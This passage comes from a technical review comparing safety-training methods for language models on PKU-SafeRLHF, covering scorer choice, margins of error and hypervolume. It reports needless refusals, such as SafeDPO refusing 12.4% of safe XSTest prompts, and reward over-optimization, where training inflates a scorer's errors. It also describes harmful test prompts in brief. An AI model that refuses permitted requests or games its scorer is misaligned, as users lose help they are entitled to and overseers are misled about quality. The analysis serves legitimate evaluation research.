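| Preference vectors | PKU-SafeRLHF | Two Llama models and Mistral-7B | 25 pairs of scales | Unified Beaver models; GPT-4o; people |
| MI-EPO | PKU-SafeRLHF-10K | Alpaca-7B | 11 | Released reward models, rescaled |

PARM and MI-EPO have the most similar setups, with the same dataset, starting model and weights. But their hypervolumes of 113.38 and 2.70 can't be compared, because the MI-EPO paper rescaled the scores. It also cut answers off at 128 tokens, while the PARM paper allowed 1,024. Their percentage gains over rewarded soups aren't comparable either, since those also depend on the scale and the reference point.

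MODPO's relabelled test uses the same starting model and kind of scorers as PARM's. But MODPO's chatbots learned from rankings that the scorers produced, while PARM learned from human rankings, so high scores were harder for it to reach. The test sets also differ. PARM cites MODPO for its data split but uses 1,500 pairs for testing and 500 for tuning, the reverse of MODPO's split.

P-GAPO, RACO and preference vectors each differ from the rest in both starting model and data, so their scores can be compared only with the baselines in the same paper. The most informative of those comparisons are between methods that differ in only one respect, such as MI-EPO and MO-ODPO, or GAPO and MGDA.

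The teams of Zhou, Li, Lin and Xie each found that rewarded soups gave a worse trade-off curve than their own method. This held whether the averaged models came from DPO or PPO, and whether training started from Alpaca or Mistral. Each team was testing a rival method, but their agreement makes it likely that averaging two separately trained models falls short of the best achievable trade-off. Averaging still takes the least computation of any way to get a whole curve from two models that a developer already has.

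## How the dataset version, baseline and scorer change the ranking

Most of the methods described so far have never been compared in the same experiment. Their experiments used different training pairs, starting models, test prompts and scorers. The table lists the main setups, where "10K" and "30K" are subsets of PKU-SafeRLHF and "full" is the full release.

| Method | Training pairs | Starting model | Test prompts | Scorers | Safe RLHF baseline |
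|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Three rounds, about 95,000 | Alpaca-7B | Own set, including red-team prompts | Unified Beaver models; GPT-4; people | – |
| Constrained DPO | BeaverTails | Llama-2-7B tuned on BeaverTails | 2,000 | Reward and cost models used in training | Released Beaver-v1 |
| MoCAN and PeCAN | 30K | Alpaca-7B | 30K test set (MoCAN only); Safe RLHF's prompts; AlpacaEval | First-round Beaver models (MoCAN only); GPT-4 Turbo | Released Beaver-v1 |
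| SACPO | 30K | Alpaca-7B | 83 from Safe RLHF; 129 from AlpacaEval | GPT-4 | Released Beaver-v1 |
| SafeDPO | 30K | Alpaca-7B tuned on the 30K answers | About 800 from the 30K test set | Unified Beaver models; GPT-4; GPT-5.1; people | Retrained |
| BSO | 30K | Qwen 2.5 0.5B; Llama 3.2 3B | 30K test set | Unified Beaver models; DeepSeek-V4 | Retrained |
| GAPO | Full | Mistral-7B-SFT | About 8,200 | First-round Beaver models; GPT-4o | Retrained |
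| Preference vectors | Full | Two Llama models; Mistral-7B | PKU-SafeRLHF and four other sources | Unified Beaver models; GPT-4o; Perspective API; people | Retrained |
| MODPO | 10,000 from BeaverTails | Alpaca-7B | About 500 | Released reward and cost models; GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | None |
| PARM | 10K | Alpaca-7B | 1,500 | Released reward and cost models | None |
| MI-EPO | 10K | Alpaca-7B | 2,000 | Released reward models, rescaled | None |

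### Which numbers can be compared

Average scores can almost never be compared across papers. For example, Safe RLHF has a helpfulness of 5.02 in the GAPO experiments, which is a raw score from the first-round reward model, and 4.23 in the SafeDPO experiments, which is on that paper's rescaled measure.

Win rates have familiar units, but they depend on the comparison model, which is usually the starting model. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with the tuned version of Alpaca-7B from which they started training, while the win rates for SACPO and MoCAN are against plain Alpaca-7B.

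Harmless ratios can be compared across papers that use the same scorer and prompts. On the 30K test prompts, GPT-4 judged 97% of Safe RLHF's answers and all of SafeDPO's harmless. On the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, GPT-5.1 judged 84.5% and 100% harmless, so SafeDPO's lead grew from 3 points to more than 15. Both the judge and the prompts changed, so either could have caused the increase.

The dataset version affects both training and testing. Safe RLHF did much better when Ji and colleagues trained it on PKU-SafeRLHF than on BeaverTails, so it is unfair to rank Constrained DPO or MODPO against methods trained on the 30K subset. Prompts are also longer in the full release, averaging 28.1 tokens compared with 18.5 in BeaverTails.

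The SACPO and CAN papers have the most closely matched setups. Both teams started from Alpaca-7B, trained on the 30K subset, compared their models with Beaver-v1 and took test prompts from the same two sources. In the CAN paper, Huang and colleagues also reused the SACPO team's instructions to the judge. The setups differ only in training settings and the version of GPT-4 used as the judge, so a reader can reasonably compare the two trade-off curves.

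### One baseline, many models

"Safe RLHF" names a procedure, and papers test very different models under that name. Beaver-v1's own developers tuned it, and everyone can test the same copy, but it comes from only the first round, and later rounds made the model much safer. A retrained baseline can start from the same model as its competitor, but its quality depends on how well a rival team ran a difficult algorithm.

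Kim and colleagues used the official Safe RLHF code and published settings, but cut the batch size to 8 to avoid running out of memory. Over three training runs, their Safe RLHF models' helpfulness had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, more than SafeDPO's 0.4-point lead in their single-run comparison.

The starting model can matter even more. Liang and colleagues retrained Safe RLHF from three models and scored the results with the unified Beaver models. From Llama-3.1-8B, Safe RLHF scored 1.58 for helpfulness and BFPO scored 0.74. The order reversed with Mistral-7B, where Safe RLHF scored −3.69, the lowest of the five methods tested, and BFPO scored 0.45.

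Their BFPO baseline also differs from the published method. Liang and colleagues rewrote its squared loss in the form of DPO, with the multiplier on each pair's log-probability gap divided by the pair's target gap. With the usual settings, a pair with one safe and one unsafe answer has the largest target gap, so at the start of training it has half as much influence as a pair whose safety labels match. This weakens the most direct training signal for safety, and may help explain why this version of BFPO scored only −1.59 for harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B.

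### The same models under two sets of Beaver scorers

Kim and colleagues scored one group of models twice, once with the first-round Beaver models and once with the unified ones. The first-round models have nearly the same data, architecture and settings as the models that the study's Safe RLHF baseline trained against. Under the first-round scorers, Safe RLHF had a helpfulness of 10 and SafeDPO 1.346.

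Those two figures are on a scale that runs from the worst model to the best, unlike the scale for the unified results. Putting both sets on the unified scale, with the starting model at 0 and helpfulness-only DPO at 10, makes the change easier to see:

| Model | Helpfulness, first-round | Helpfulness, unified | Harmless ratio, first-round | Harmless ratio, unified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0 | 0 | 45.3% | 45.5% |
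| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 10 | 10 | 36.0% | 37.6% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 8.5 | 9.1 | 48.9% | 49.8% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | −0.4 | 0.5 | 73.0% | 75.7% |
| SafeDPO | 2.5 | 4.6 | 96.0% | 96.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 21.0 | 4.2 | 91.3% | 89.0% |

The DPO models' helpfulness scores barely change, and SafeDPO's rises by two points. Safe RLHF's score falls by four fifths, from twice that of a model trained only for helpfulness to slightly below SafeDPO's.

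The ranking on average harmlessness also changes with the cost model. Safe RLHF scores 11.8 to SafeDPO's 7.7 under the first-round cost model, but 3.6 to SafeDPO's 6.0 under the unified one. SafeDPO has the higher harmless ratio under both, and the ratios hardly change. Training against a cost model seems to have pushed answers that were already on the safe side to extreme scores, which inflates the average but barely affects the share of answers counted as harmless.

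Under the unified models, SafeDPO scored about 1.1 points higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness, averaged over three training runs. Safe RLHF's results varied enough that this lead could still be due to chance. The difference in average cost, −6.23 against −2.66, is less likely to be due to chance.

### Over-optimization and the unified models

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop to over-optimization. A scorer's output is part real quality and part error, and training favors answers that are high in either. Suppose quality and error vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, and a method picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers. That answer will score about 3.5 points above average, but only half of the gain is quality. An exact copy of the scorer makes the same errors, so it also gives 3.5. A scorer with unrelated errors gives 1.8, which is the true gain. If the two scorers' errors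 have a correlation of 0.5, the second scorer gives 2.7.

Kim and colleagues call the unified models independent. They are independent enough to reveal Safe RLHF's inflated score, but they probably share some errors with the first-round models, because the same group built both and the unified models' training data include the first round. Any habit the annotators had in every round, such as favoring long answers, would carry over to both sets of scorers.

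The comparison may also favor SafeDPO, because it and the unified models used as scorers both learned from the Peking University group's labels. Liang and colleagues describe the unified models as trained on PKU-SafeRLHF. If the labels are systematically wrong about some kind of answer, SafeDPO can learn the mistake and the scorers can reward it. The effect is probably weaker than for Safe RLHF, which sampled new answers and was optimized for hours against a particular model's scores.

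The same concern applies to GAPO, MoCAN and MODPO's relabelled test, where the scorers had also supplied the training signal.

### Language-model judges

Most of these models are trained without a judge such as GPT-4, so they cannot over-optimize against it directly. But safety affects the judge's helpfulness scores, as the SACPO team had noticed. On GPT-4's ten-point scale, Kim and colleagues' model trained on harmlessness rankings scored 6.69 for helpfulness, and the one trained on helpfulness rankings scored 4.32. The unified reward model had scored them 0.5 and 10, respectively.

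In one test prompt, a user wants to hack a smart toaster to burn someone's food. The answer from the helpfulness-only DPO model described where to look for tutorials and known vulnerabilities. The SafeDPO model's answer advised against the hack and recommended recipes that need no electrical appliances. GPT-4 rated both answers for helpfulness out of 10 under three different sets of instructions. It gave the SafeDPO answer 8 each time and the DPO answer 2, 4 and 1.

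The instructions matter as well. Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each model with the starting model under their own instructions, which grade one answer at a time, and under those from the Safe RLHF and CAN papers, which show both answers together. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won:

| Instructions from | Safe RLHF, helpfulness | SafeDPO, helpfulness | Safe RLHF, harmlessness | SafeDPO, harmlessness |
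|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDPO | 77.7% | 84.1% | 46.0% | 48.8% |
| Safe RLHF | 85.5% | 91.6% | 84.9% | 90.0% |
| CAN | 67.5% | 91.6% | 68.8% | 87.5% |

SafeDPO is ahead in every row, but its lead on harmlessness ranges from 3 to 19 points. Grading answers one at a time produces many ties, which accounts for the low harmlessness figures in the top row. The wording of the safety instructions may also contribute, because Huang and colleagues began them by telling the judge to evaluate "the helpfulness and quality of the responses".

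GPT-4's score for a single reply can change greatly with the scoring instructions. In one example, a user wants to punch a sloppy colleague, and Beaver-v1 advises talking to the colleague and explaining the problem. GPT-4 gave this reply 10 for helpfulness under the SafeDPO instructions and 1 under the CAN instructions. The score for PeCAN's similar advice fell from 9 to 1, while MoCAN's fell only from 9 to 8. The CAN instructions ask for two scores on one line, so GPT-4 may have assigned some scores to the wrong answer.

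To remove the effect of safety, Kim and colleagues had GPT-5.1 compare helpfulness only where both answers were safe. SafeDPO still won 59.7% of these comparisons against Safe RLHF and 62.1% against helpfulness-only DPO. The second result is surprising because the unified reward model scores helpfulness-only DPO twice as high as SafeDPO. The filter may partly explain this, since helpfulness-only DPO answers most of these prompts unsafely, and the percentages imply that only about 285 pairs were left. A judge biased toward caution can also favor the more cautious answer even when both are safe.

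### Human judges and the meaning of "helpful"

Kim and colleagues also had people label answers from three of the models. They took the last 100 questions of the 30K test set and generated two answers per question with each model. Five annotators who had passed a screening test marked every answer as safe or unsafe and as helpful or unhelpful. The table shows their labels beside the automatic ones, with helpfulness first and the share of safe answers second.

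| Scorer | Starting model | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unified Beaver models | 0 / 45.5% | 4.23 / 89.0% | 4.61 / 96.9% |
| GPT-4 | 4.25 / 53.0% | 7.68 / 96.6% | 8.14 / 100% |
| People | 86.8% / 43.0% | 49.7% / 93.2% | 49.9% / 94.3% |

The starting model is by far the least safe under all three scorers. Human raters found almost no difference between SafeDPO and Safe RLHF, although with 200 answers per method they could have missed a gap of about 5 points. They judged about 6% of SafeDPO's answers unsafe, whereas GPT-4 had found none unsafe on a larger set of prompts that included these.

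On helpfulness the order reverses. The starting model comes last under both automatic scorers and first by a wide margin among people.

Kim and colleagues explain the reversal with the example of a frustrated user who asks how to abuse a pet without anyone noticing. One answer suggests spreading the cruelty over weeks and preparing an alibi. The other suggests breathing exercises, breaks and talking to a friend or a professional. Kim and colleagues told their annotators to mark the abuse plan as helpful but harmful, and the coping advice as harmless but unhelpful. They say PKU-SafeRLHF often labels answers like the coping advice as both safe and more helpful.

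The annotators in this test judged helpfulness by whether the answer did what the user asked. Under the dataset's labels, an answer can also get credit for addressing the need behind the request, in this case the user's frustration. The labels are inconsistent about this, even though the dataset's handbook excludes safety from helpfulness. In the serial-killer pair from the Safe RLHF paper, the planning advice is supposed to win on helpfulness, but in the bribery pair the legal warning won. A reward model trained on such rankings learns a mixture of the two definitions of helpfulness.

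Under the literal definition, a model that refuses to help with crimes has to lose helpfulness on a test made up mostly of harmful questions. A fairer measure is the share of answers that were both safe and helpful, which can only be bounded from the published percentages. For the starting model, this share is at most 43.0%, the share of safe answers. It is at least 44.2% for SafeDPO (94.3% + 49.9% − 100%) and, by the same calculation, at least 42.9% for Safe RLHF. So SafeDPO did at least as well as the starting model by this measure, even though people rated the starting model far more helpful.

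Human judges in a test by Liang and colleagues ranked four methods on harmlessness in much the same order as the automatic scorers did, with BFPO clearly last. On helpfulness, the judges gave BFPO a win rate of 52.3% and Safe RLHF 31.8%. GPT-4o, however, had rated Safe RLHF as more helpful than BFPO for both Llama models and less helpful only for Mistral.

### The re-run of MoCAN and PeCAN

The scorer also bears on a puzzling result for the two versions of CAN. Kim and colleagues trained MoCAN and PeCAN from Alpaca-7B on the 30K subset, using the official code without modifications, and scored them with the unified Beaver models:

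| Method | λ | Helpfulness | Harmless ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCAN | 0.1 | 5.97 | 40.5% |
| MoCAN | 0.5 | 6.51 | 40.1% |
| MoCAN | 0.9 | 6.02 | 45.1% |
| MoCAN | 2.0 | 5.97 | 49.8% |
| PeCAN | 0.15 | 5.35 | 48.4% |
| PeCAN | 1.0 | 0.85 | 87.9% |
| PeCAN | 3.2 | 0.61 | 90.6% |

As expected, PeCAN becomes much safer as λ rises. MoCAN stays close to the starting model's 45.5% at every setting, although it was slightly better than PeCAN in the original experiments.

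Huang and colleagues reported gains in average safety and win rates but no harmless ratio, so there is no published ratio for the new one to contradict. But the gains were large, with MoCAN's average safety at λ = 2 about 5 points above Alpaca-7B's. On the same first-round scale, a gain of that size would raise the SafeDPO team's starting model to the level of their DPO model trained on harmlessness rankings, which gave 73% harmless answers.

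Over-optimization may explain part of the original gain, but probably not the whole gap. Safe RLHF's harmless ratio fell by only 2 points when the unified scorers replaced the first-round ones. GPT-4 Turbo, which had no role in training, had also rated MoCAN as safe.

More likely, the re-run trained a different model. Raising λ from 0.1 to 2 improved average safety by about 6.4 points in the original experiments but by only 1.4 in the re-run, as if the new training labels had hardly depended on λ. A general fault in the training code is less likely because PeCAN succeeded. MoCAN relabels the pairs with the Beaver models and PeCAN with its own DPO models, so a problem in loading or applying the Beaver models would affect only MoCAN. This explanation is a guess. Scoring the re-run models with the first-round cost model would show whether they reproduce the published gains, but Kim and colleagues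 don't report doing this. Until the cause is known, the re-run is weak evidence that MoCAN itself is unsafe.

### Outside checks on the labels

Every Beaver scorer inherits the dataset's labels, so it matters whether anyone outside the Peking University group would agree with them. Ji and colleagues provide one check in their comparison of moderation tools, which companies use to filter harmful text. They were promoting their own classifier, but the results also show how closely other developers' tools match the safety labels:

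| Tool | Agreement with the labels | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 88% | 87% | 10.7% |
| Llama Guard (Meta) | 78% | 59% | 5.5% |
| Perspective API (Google) | 53% | 11% | 5.3% |
| Moderation API (OpenAI) | 53% | 5% | 0.2% |

It is reassuring that Llama Guard 2, built by a company with no stake in the dataset, matches the labels on almost nine answers in ten. The disagreements could be errors by the model or in the labels, or they could reflect different definitions of harm. When Tran and colleagues cleaned the 30K data, their classifier found a clearly less safe answer ranked as the safer one in only 2% of pairs, which also suggests that gross errors are uncommon.

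The two weakest tools mostly measure something other than harmfulness. Perspective API detects toxic language, so it can miss a politely written guide to laundering money. This explains an odd result in the study by Liang and colleagues, who added Perspective API as a third scorer. On both Llama models, it scored Safe RLHF and rewarded soups as the most toxic of the five methods, although the unified cost model scored them as the two most harmless. A paper that used only Perspective API would have ranked the methods almost backwards on these models. On Mistral, it scored the same two methods as the least toxic. The differences are tiny, since all the Perspective API averages were between 0.04 and 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

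Language-model judges did better in the same study. For Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o ranked the five methods on harmlessness in the same order as the unified cost model. For the other two starting models, the two rankings differed only in the order of the three safest methods.

### The case for model scorers

Reward and cost models remain the usual choice mainly because human grading is slow and expensive. The GAPO comparison covered seven models and about 8,200 prompts, or more than 57,000 answers. At a minute per answer, one annotator would need about 120 working days to grade them all, and would have to grade a new set of answers for every new setting. Without automatic scoring, most university groups could not produce a trade-off curve with 11 points and several baselines.

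A published scorer also always gives the same answer the same score, and anyone can download it years later. Commercial judges change over time, and Kim and colleagues used GPT-4 at first but GPT-5.1 for the tests they added later, so their results come from two different judges.

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation is still the gold standard, but argue that their scorers are a good substitute. They collected answers from several models, including some unlike those in the training data, and had people and the scorers evaluate the answers. The two sets of rankings agreed closely on helpfulness and harmlessness. The scorers' rankings of successive Beaver models, and of different sizes within the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, were also consistent with what other researchers had reported.

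This is good evidence for using the scorer on models that were never trained against it. Meta, Alibaba and Google did not train their chatbots against a Beaver reward model, so its errors are unlikely to favor one over another. The Beaver chatbots were trained against scorers from the same group, so their rising scores are less informative, although human judges also preferred Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B by a wide margin.

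## What a helpfulness-harmlessness curve can and cannot show

A trade-off curve becomes useful evidence when one team trains every method from the same starting model on the same version of the dataset, then uses one scorer to grade the answers to one set of prompts. This avoids most of the problems with comparing results from different papers.

A curve can show whether changing a setting has the intended effect. When Kim and colleagues re-ran PeCAN and MoCAN, raising λ made PeCAN much safer but barely changed MoCAN, which suggests that something went wrong with the MoCAN run.

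A curve can also show that one method beats another on both axes. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares Llama3.2-3B trained with Safe RLHF and with the paper's own method, RePO. The RePO model's average reward was 1.4 points higher, and 91.5% of its answers had a cost of zero or less, compared with 76.7% for Safe RLHF. RePO did better on those test prompts as scored by the first-round Beaver models, which both methods had also trained against.

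Finally, a curve shows how much helpfulness is lost as harmlessness improves. In the SACPO experiments, lowering the KL weight of the safety step from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the harmlessness win rate by 12.5 points and reduced helpfulness by 0.9 points. Lowering it to 0.025 raised harmlessness by another 10.8 points and reduced helpfulness by 3.7. Lowering it further to 0.01 reduced helpfulness by 5.8 more points and did not improve harmlessness, so a developer who trusted the curve would stop at 0.025.

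### Rare harm behind a good average

Suppose 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −5 and the other 10% have a cost of +10. The average is −3.5, which would meet even the limit of −3 that Dai and colleagues set in their later rounds. A second model whose answers all cost −3 looks slightly worse on a plot of average cost, although it never gives a harmful answer:

| | First model | Second model |
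|---|---|---|
| Average cost | −3.5 | −3 |
| Harmless ratio | 90% | 100% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth | +10 | −3 |

The three-answer example had the same flaw, since a model could meet the limit while giving the harmful answer one time in three. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation" and found it in trained models. Their Safe RLHF version of Llama3.2-3B had an average cost of −6.92, yet 23% of its answers had a cost above zero. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, with 9% of its answers above zero.

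They also started training from a model whose average cost was already below zero although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training under an average limit did not make it safer, because the limit gave the algorithm no reason to change anything. RePO did reduce the number of unsafe answers. It maximizes

E[R(x, y) − λ·max(C(x, y), 0)]

minus the usual KL penalty. CS-RLHF takes the maximum after averaging the costs, whereas RePO takes it for each answer first. A very safe answer then counts as zero instead of −10, so it can't pay for a harmful one.

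Another remedy is to measure the worst answers directly. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) is the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst tenth, and *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to use it as a training objective. Plotting CVaR instead of average cost can change which model looks safer. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on BeaverTails with Safe RLHF and with several versions of RAD, which compares a model's whole distribution of costs with the starting model's. The version that used CVaR had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF but a lower cost among its worst answers. Both differences were more than four times their standard deviation across three random seeds.

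The harmless ratio doesn't let very safe responses offset harmful ones, but, like the strict rule, it ignores severity. Two models with a ratio of 97% could differ greatly in how much damage the other 3% of their responses would do.

### How many prompts a point needs

Every point on a curve is an estimate from a sample of prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, give the usual formula for the 95% margin of error of a measured rate p on N prompts:

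margin = 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/N)

The margin is largest at p = 50%. For some of the test sets in this field it comes to:

| Test set | Prompts | Margin at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF's red-team prompts | 83 | 10.8 points |
| SACPO's AlpacaEval prompts | 129 | 8.6 points |
| SafeDPO's test prompts from the 30K subset | about 800 | 3.5 points |
| GAPO's test prompts | about 8,200 | 1.1 points |

These margins make the trade-offs read off the SACPO curve less reliable. Safety rose by 22 points over the whole sweep, which is too large a change for chance to explain easily. But the 0.9-point loss of helpfulness in the first step is the difference between two win rates that each have a margin of nearly 8 points, so the true loss could be zero or several times larger.

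Bowyer and colleagues warn that the formula understates uncertainty on small tests. In their simulations with 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The formula also fails when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. SafeDPO gave harmless answers to all 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, so the formula gives a margin of error of zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval instead. For 200 out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 98.1% to 100%.

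Testing two models on the same prompts can make the comparison more precise, because some prompts are hard for both models and that shared difficulty cancels out. Suppose one model is safe on 70 of 83 prompts and another on 62, a gap of 9.6 points. If the models answered separate sets of prompts, the margin of error would be 12.2 points and the result would be inconclusive. If they answered the same prompts and disagreed on only eight, all in the first model's favor, the margin would be 6.3 points and the gap would probably be real. If they disagreed on 28, with 18 in the first model's favor and 10 in the second's, the margin would be 12.3 points, about the same as with separate prompts. Readers need the results for each prompt to tell these cases apart.

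Related prompts provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. The Peking University group had models write several questions at a time and add motives to existing questions, so a large test set may contain many variations on the same request. Treating these variations as independent makes the margin of error too small.

Evaluating on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. The least stable version of RAD gave safe answers 88% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across three seeds. A curve with one run per setting cannot show whether a better result comes from the method or from a lucky run.

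### Hypervolume and the choice of a corner

Hypervolume reduces a front to one number, but the choice of reference point can decide which method wins.

Suppose one method produces two models, with helpfulness and harmlessness scores of (1, 5) and (5, 1), and a rival method produces one balanced model at (3.5, 3.5). With the reference point at (0, 0), the two models cover rectangles of area 5 each that overlap in a square of area 1, for a total of 9. The balanced model covers more, 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25. A more distant reference point favors extreme scores over balanced ones. At (−5, −5), the two rectangles have area 60 each and overlap by 36, for a total of 84, which is more than the balanced model's 8.5 × 8.5 = 72.25.

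Some papers compute the reference point from the data. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, take the worst score on each objective across all methods and preference weights, then subtract 10% of the range. This puts every result inside the measured area, but it makes the comparison between two methods depend on the others in the experiment. With only the three models above, the rule gives a reference point of (0.6, 0.6), and the balanced model has the larger area, 8.41 to 3.36. Adding a useless baseline at (−4, −4) moves the reference point to (−4.9, −4.9), and the balanced model then has the smaller area, 70.6 to 82.0, although neither method has changed.

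The ranking can flip only if the two fronts cross. If one front lies entirely beyond the other, it has the larger hypervolume from any reference point below both. That appears to hold for Lee and colleagues' main result on BeaverTails, where their method, MAESTRO, traced the outermost front and scored 10.59, against 9.48 for the best baseline in their table. The size of a lead still depends on the reference point. A model at (4, 4) covers 78% more area than one at (3, 3) when measured from (0, 0), but only 27% more from (−5, −5). PARM's 14.1% gain over GenARM would also change.

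Lee and colleagues also report each method's lowest weighted score across all preference weights, a measure that needs no reference point. For harmlessness and helpfulness, MAESTRO's lowest score was 0.76, compared with 0.41 for the same baseline. This score would matter more than the total area to a user who wants the balance that a method serves worst. The lowest score still depends on the zero points and scales of the rewards.

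### Points that weighted sums miss

Most of the multi-objective methods aim for the best weighted sum of the two scores, and some good models may not be best for any weight. Take three models with scores for helpfulness and harmlessness:

| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Weighted sum with weight w on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 5 − 4w |
| B | 5 | 1 | 1 + 4w |
| C | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

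C is on the Pareto front because A is less helpful than C and B is less harmless. But for every weight, A or B has a weighted sum of at least 3, which is more than C's, so no weight selects C. A limit on harmlessness can select it, since a developer who wants the most helpful model with a harmlessness score of at least 2 will choose C.

An ideal model would have no such gaps because it could reproduce any random mixture of two models, so its front would never bend inward. For example, a system that flipped a coin to send each request to A or B would average 3 on both objectives, which beats C. A real network may not be able to reproduce such mixtures, and then a sweep of fixed weights can miss useful models that a method with a limit could find.

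The coin flip also works only because both axes are averages. If harmlessness were the average score of the worst tenth of answers, most of the mixture's worst answers could come from B, and the mixture might score little better than B alone. A front based on worst-case scores can therefore bend inward even for an ideal model.

Evenly spaced weights also tend to give unevenly spaced points. Das and Dennis described this drawback of weighted sums in 1997, and Lee and colleagues cite it. In the three-answer example, lowering the weight on helpfulness from 0.8 to 0.5 moves the model about twice as far along the curve as lowering it from 0.5 to 0.2. So a gap between plotted points may only mean that nobody tried the weights in between.

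For models that are given preference weights in their prompt, the preference weights used in training also matter. Lee and colleagues found that training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness but collapsed the Pareto front for humor and helpfulness. MAESTRO instead shifts training toward the weights on which the current model performs worst.

### Needless refusals

A test made up of harmful requests can't reveal over-refusal. A useless model that refuses everything would get the same scores as a model that refuses only harmful requests, because both would refuse every request on the test.

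PKU-SafeRLHF is less extreme, but most of its prompts seek harm. Kim and colleagues therefore also tested their models on XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. GPT-5.1 judged the answers, and partial refusals of safe prompts counted as refusals.

| Method | Harmless ratio on unsafe prompts | Safe prompts refused |
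|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness rankings | 14.5% | 0% |
| DPO, unsafe winners removed | 26.5% | 0.4% |
| DPO, harmlessness rankings | 81.5% | 4.0% |
| Safe RLHF | 84.5% | 3.2% |
| P-SACPO | 84.5% | 1.2% |
| SACPO | 86.0% | 2.4% |
| SafeDPO | 100% | 12.4% |

On the 30K test prompts, SafeDPO beat Safe RLHF on both the harmless ratio and helpfulness, but those scores did not show that it also refuses more safe prompts. On XSTest, SafeDPO refused 31 of the 250 safe prompts, while Safe RLHF refused 8. The Wilson intervals are 8.9% to 17.1% for SafeDPO and 1.6% to 6.2% for Safe RLHF, so chance is an unlikely explanation for the difference. The four methods in the middle of the table are too close for this test to rank them.

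Whether SafeDPO's extra refusals are justified depends on what people ask. Suppose that out of 10,000 requests, 100 are harmful and 200 are safe but look suspicious, and that both models behave as they did on XSTest. Switching from Safe RLHF to SafeDPO would prevent about 16 harmful answers and add about 18 needless refusals. If only 10 requests were harmful, the switch would prevent fewer than two harmful answers and still add about 18 needless refusals. Neither PKU-SafeRLHF nor XSTest has the mix of requests that a public chatbot receives, so neither can show which model would be better for one.

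### Does the trade-off belong to the task or the training?

For some requests, such as one for working bomb instructions, a safe response has to be less helpful, and no training method will change that. But a downward-sloping curve does not prove that safety has to reduce helpfulness in general.

Being harmless on one request does not conflict with being helpful on another. A model can refuse to explain how to build a bomb and still give an excellent cake recipe, so if safety training makes its recipes worse, the flaw is in the training.

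Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind CAN, argue in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that the data cause much of the trade-off. They sampled 16, 32 and 64 answers per prompt and graded their safety with Llama Guard and their helpfulness with a language-model judge. On pure safety prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, more than 30% of the answers got the lowest helpfulness score, and drawing more samples barely changed the score distribution.

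More samples did not help training either. The team ran DPO on the best safe answer and the worst unsafe answer to each prompt, training for helpfulness and safety one after the other. The resulting models were at least 97.5% harmless, but their helpfulness win rates were only 34% to 46%, below the starting model's 50%. Training on both kinds of data at once raised the win rate to 53% or 54%, but extra samples still did not help.

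Huang and colleagues conclude that a prompt with a single purpose limits how well any answer can score on both objectives. Their method, MORA, finds prompts that get unhelpful answers and has a language model merge each with a different kind of request. To take an invented example, a question about picking locks could become one about protecting a house, in which the user also asks how burglars get in. The model being trained then answers several versions of each merged prompt. MORA keeps the versions that get both acceptable and unacceptable answers, chooses the one with the widest gap in score between them, and uses its highest- and lowest-scoring answers as a pair for DPO.

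The team replaced the pure safety data with 5,856 of these new examples. The table shows results for Llama 3 after training on safety and helpfulness data together, where the other methods used the 10K subset for safety:

| Method | Harmless answers | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| DPO on the mixed data | 56.2% | 71.1% |
| MODPO | 69.4% | 75.0% |
| MO-ODPO | 95.0% | 69.1% |
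| MORA | 96.5% | 79.1% |

MORA's model scores best on both measures, so the other methods had not reached a limit imposed by the task. Because the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and the helpfulness prompts from AlpacaEval, a perfect model could score 100% on the first set and win nearly every comparison on the second. The experiment therefore tests whether safety training worsens answers to ordinary requests, which is the part of the trade-off that better training should be able to remove. It doesn't test whether a model can help more with harmful requests.

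The evidence also does not fully support the claim that prompts set the ceiling. A merged request contains something harmless to help with, so a higher helpfulness score on it does not show what scores were possible on the original. Sampling 64 answers from one model can find only answers that model is likely to write. The bribery example from PKU-SafeRLHF shows that some harm-seeking prompts have answers that score well on both objectives.

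MORA's success may come from its choice of unusually clear-cut pairs as well as from its new prompts. In another experiment, the team added up to 5,000 MORA examples to the 10K safety data. Helpfulness rose steadily to a win rate of about 73% while harmlessness stayed above 97%. These results support the method, but the amount of training data also grew. A fairer test would add the same number of ordinary prompts with pairs chosen in the same way.

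The choice of objectives affects the curve too. Lee and colleagues trained models to write summaries that were both good and faithful to the original. Their two scorers were almost independent, so there was little trade-off to plot.

### Other prompts, larger models and longer conversations

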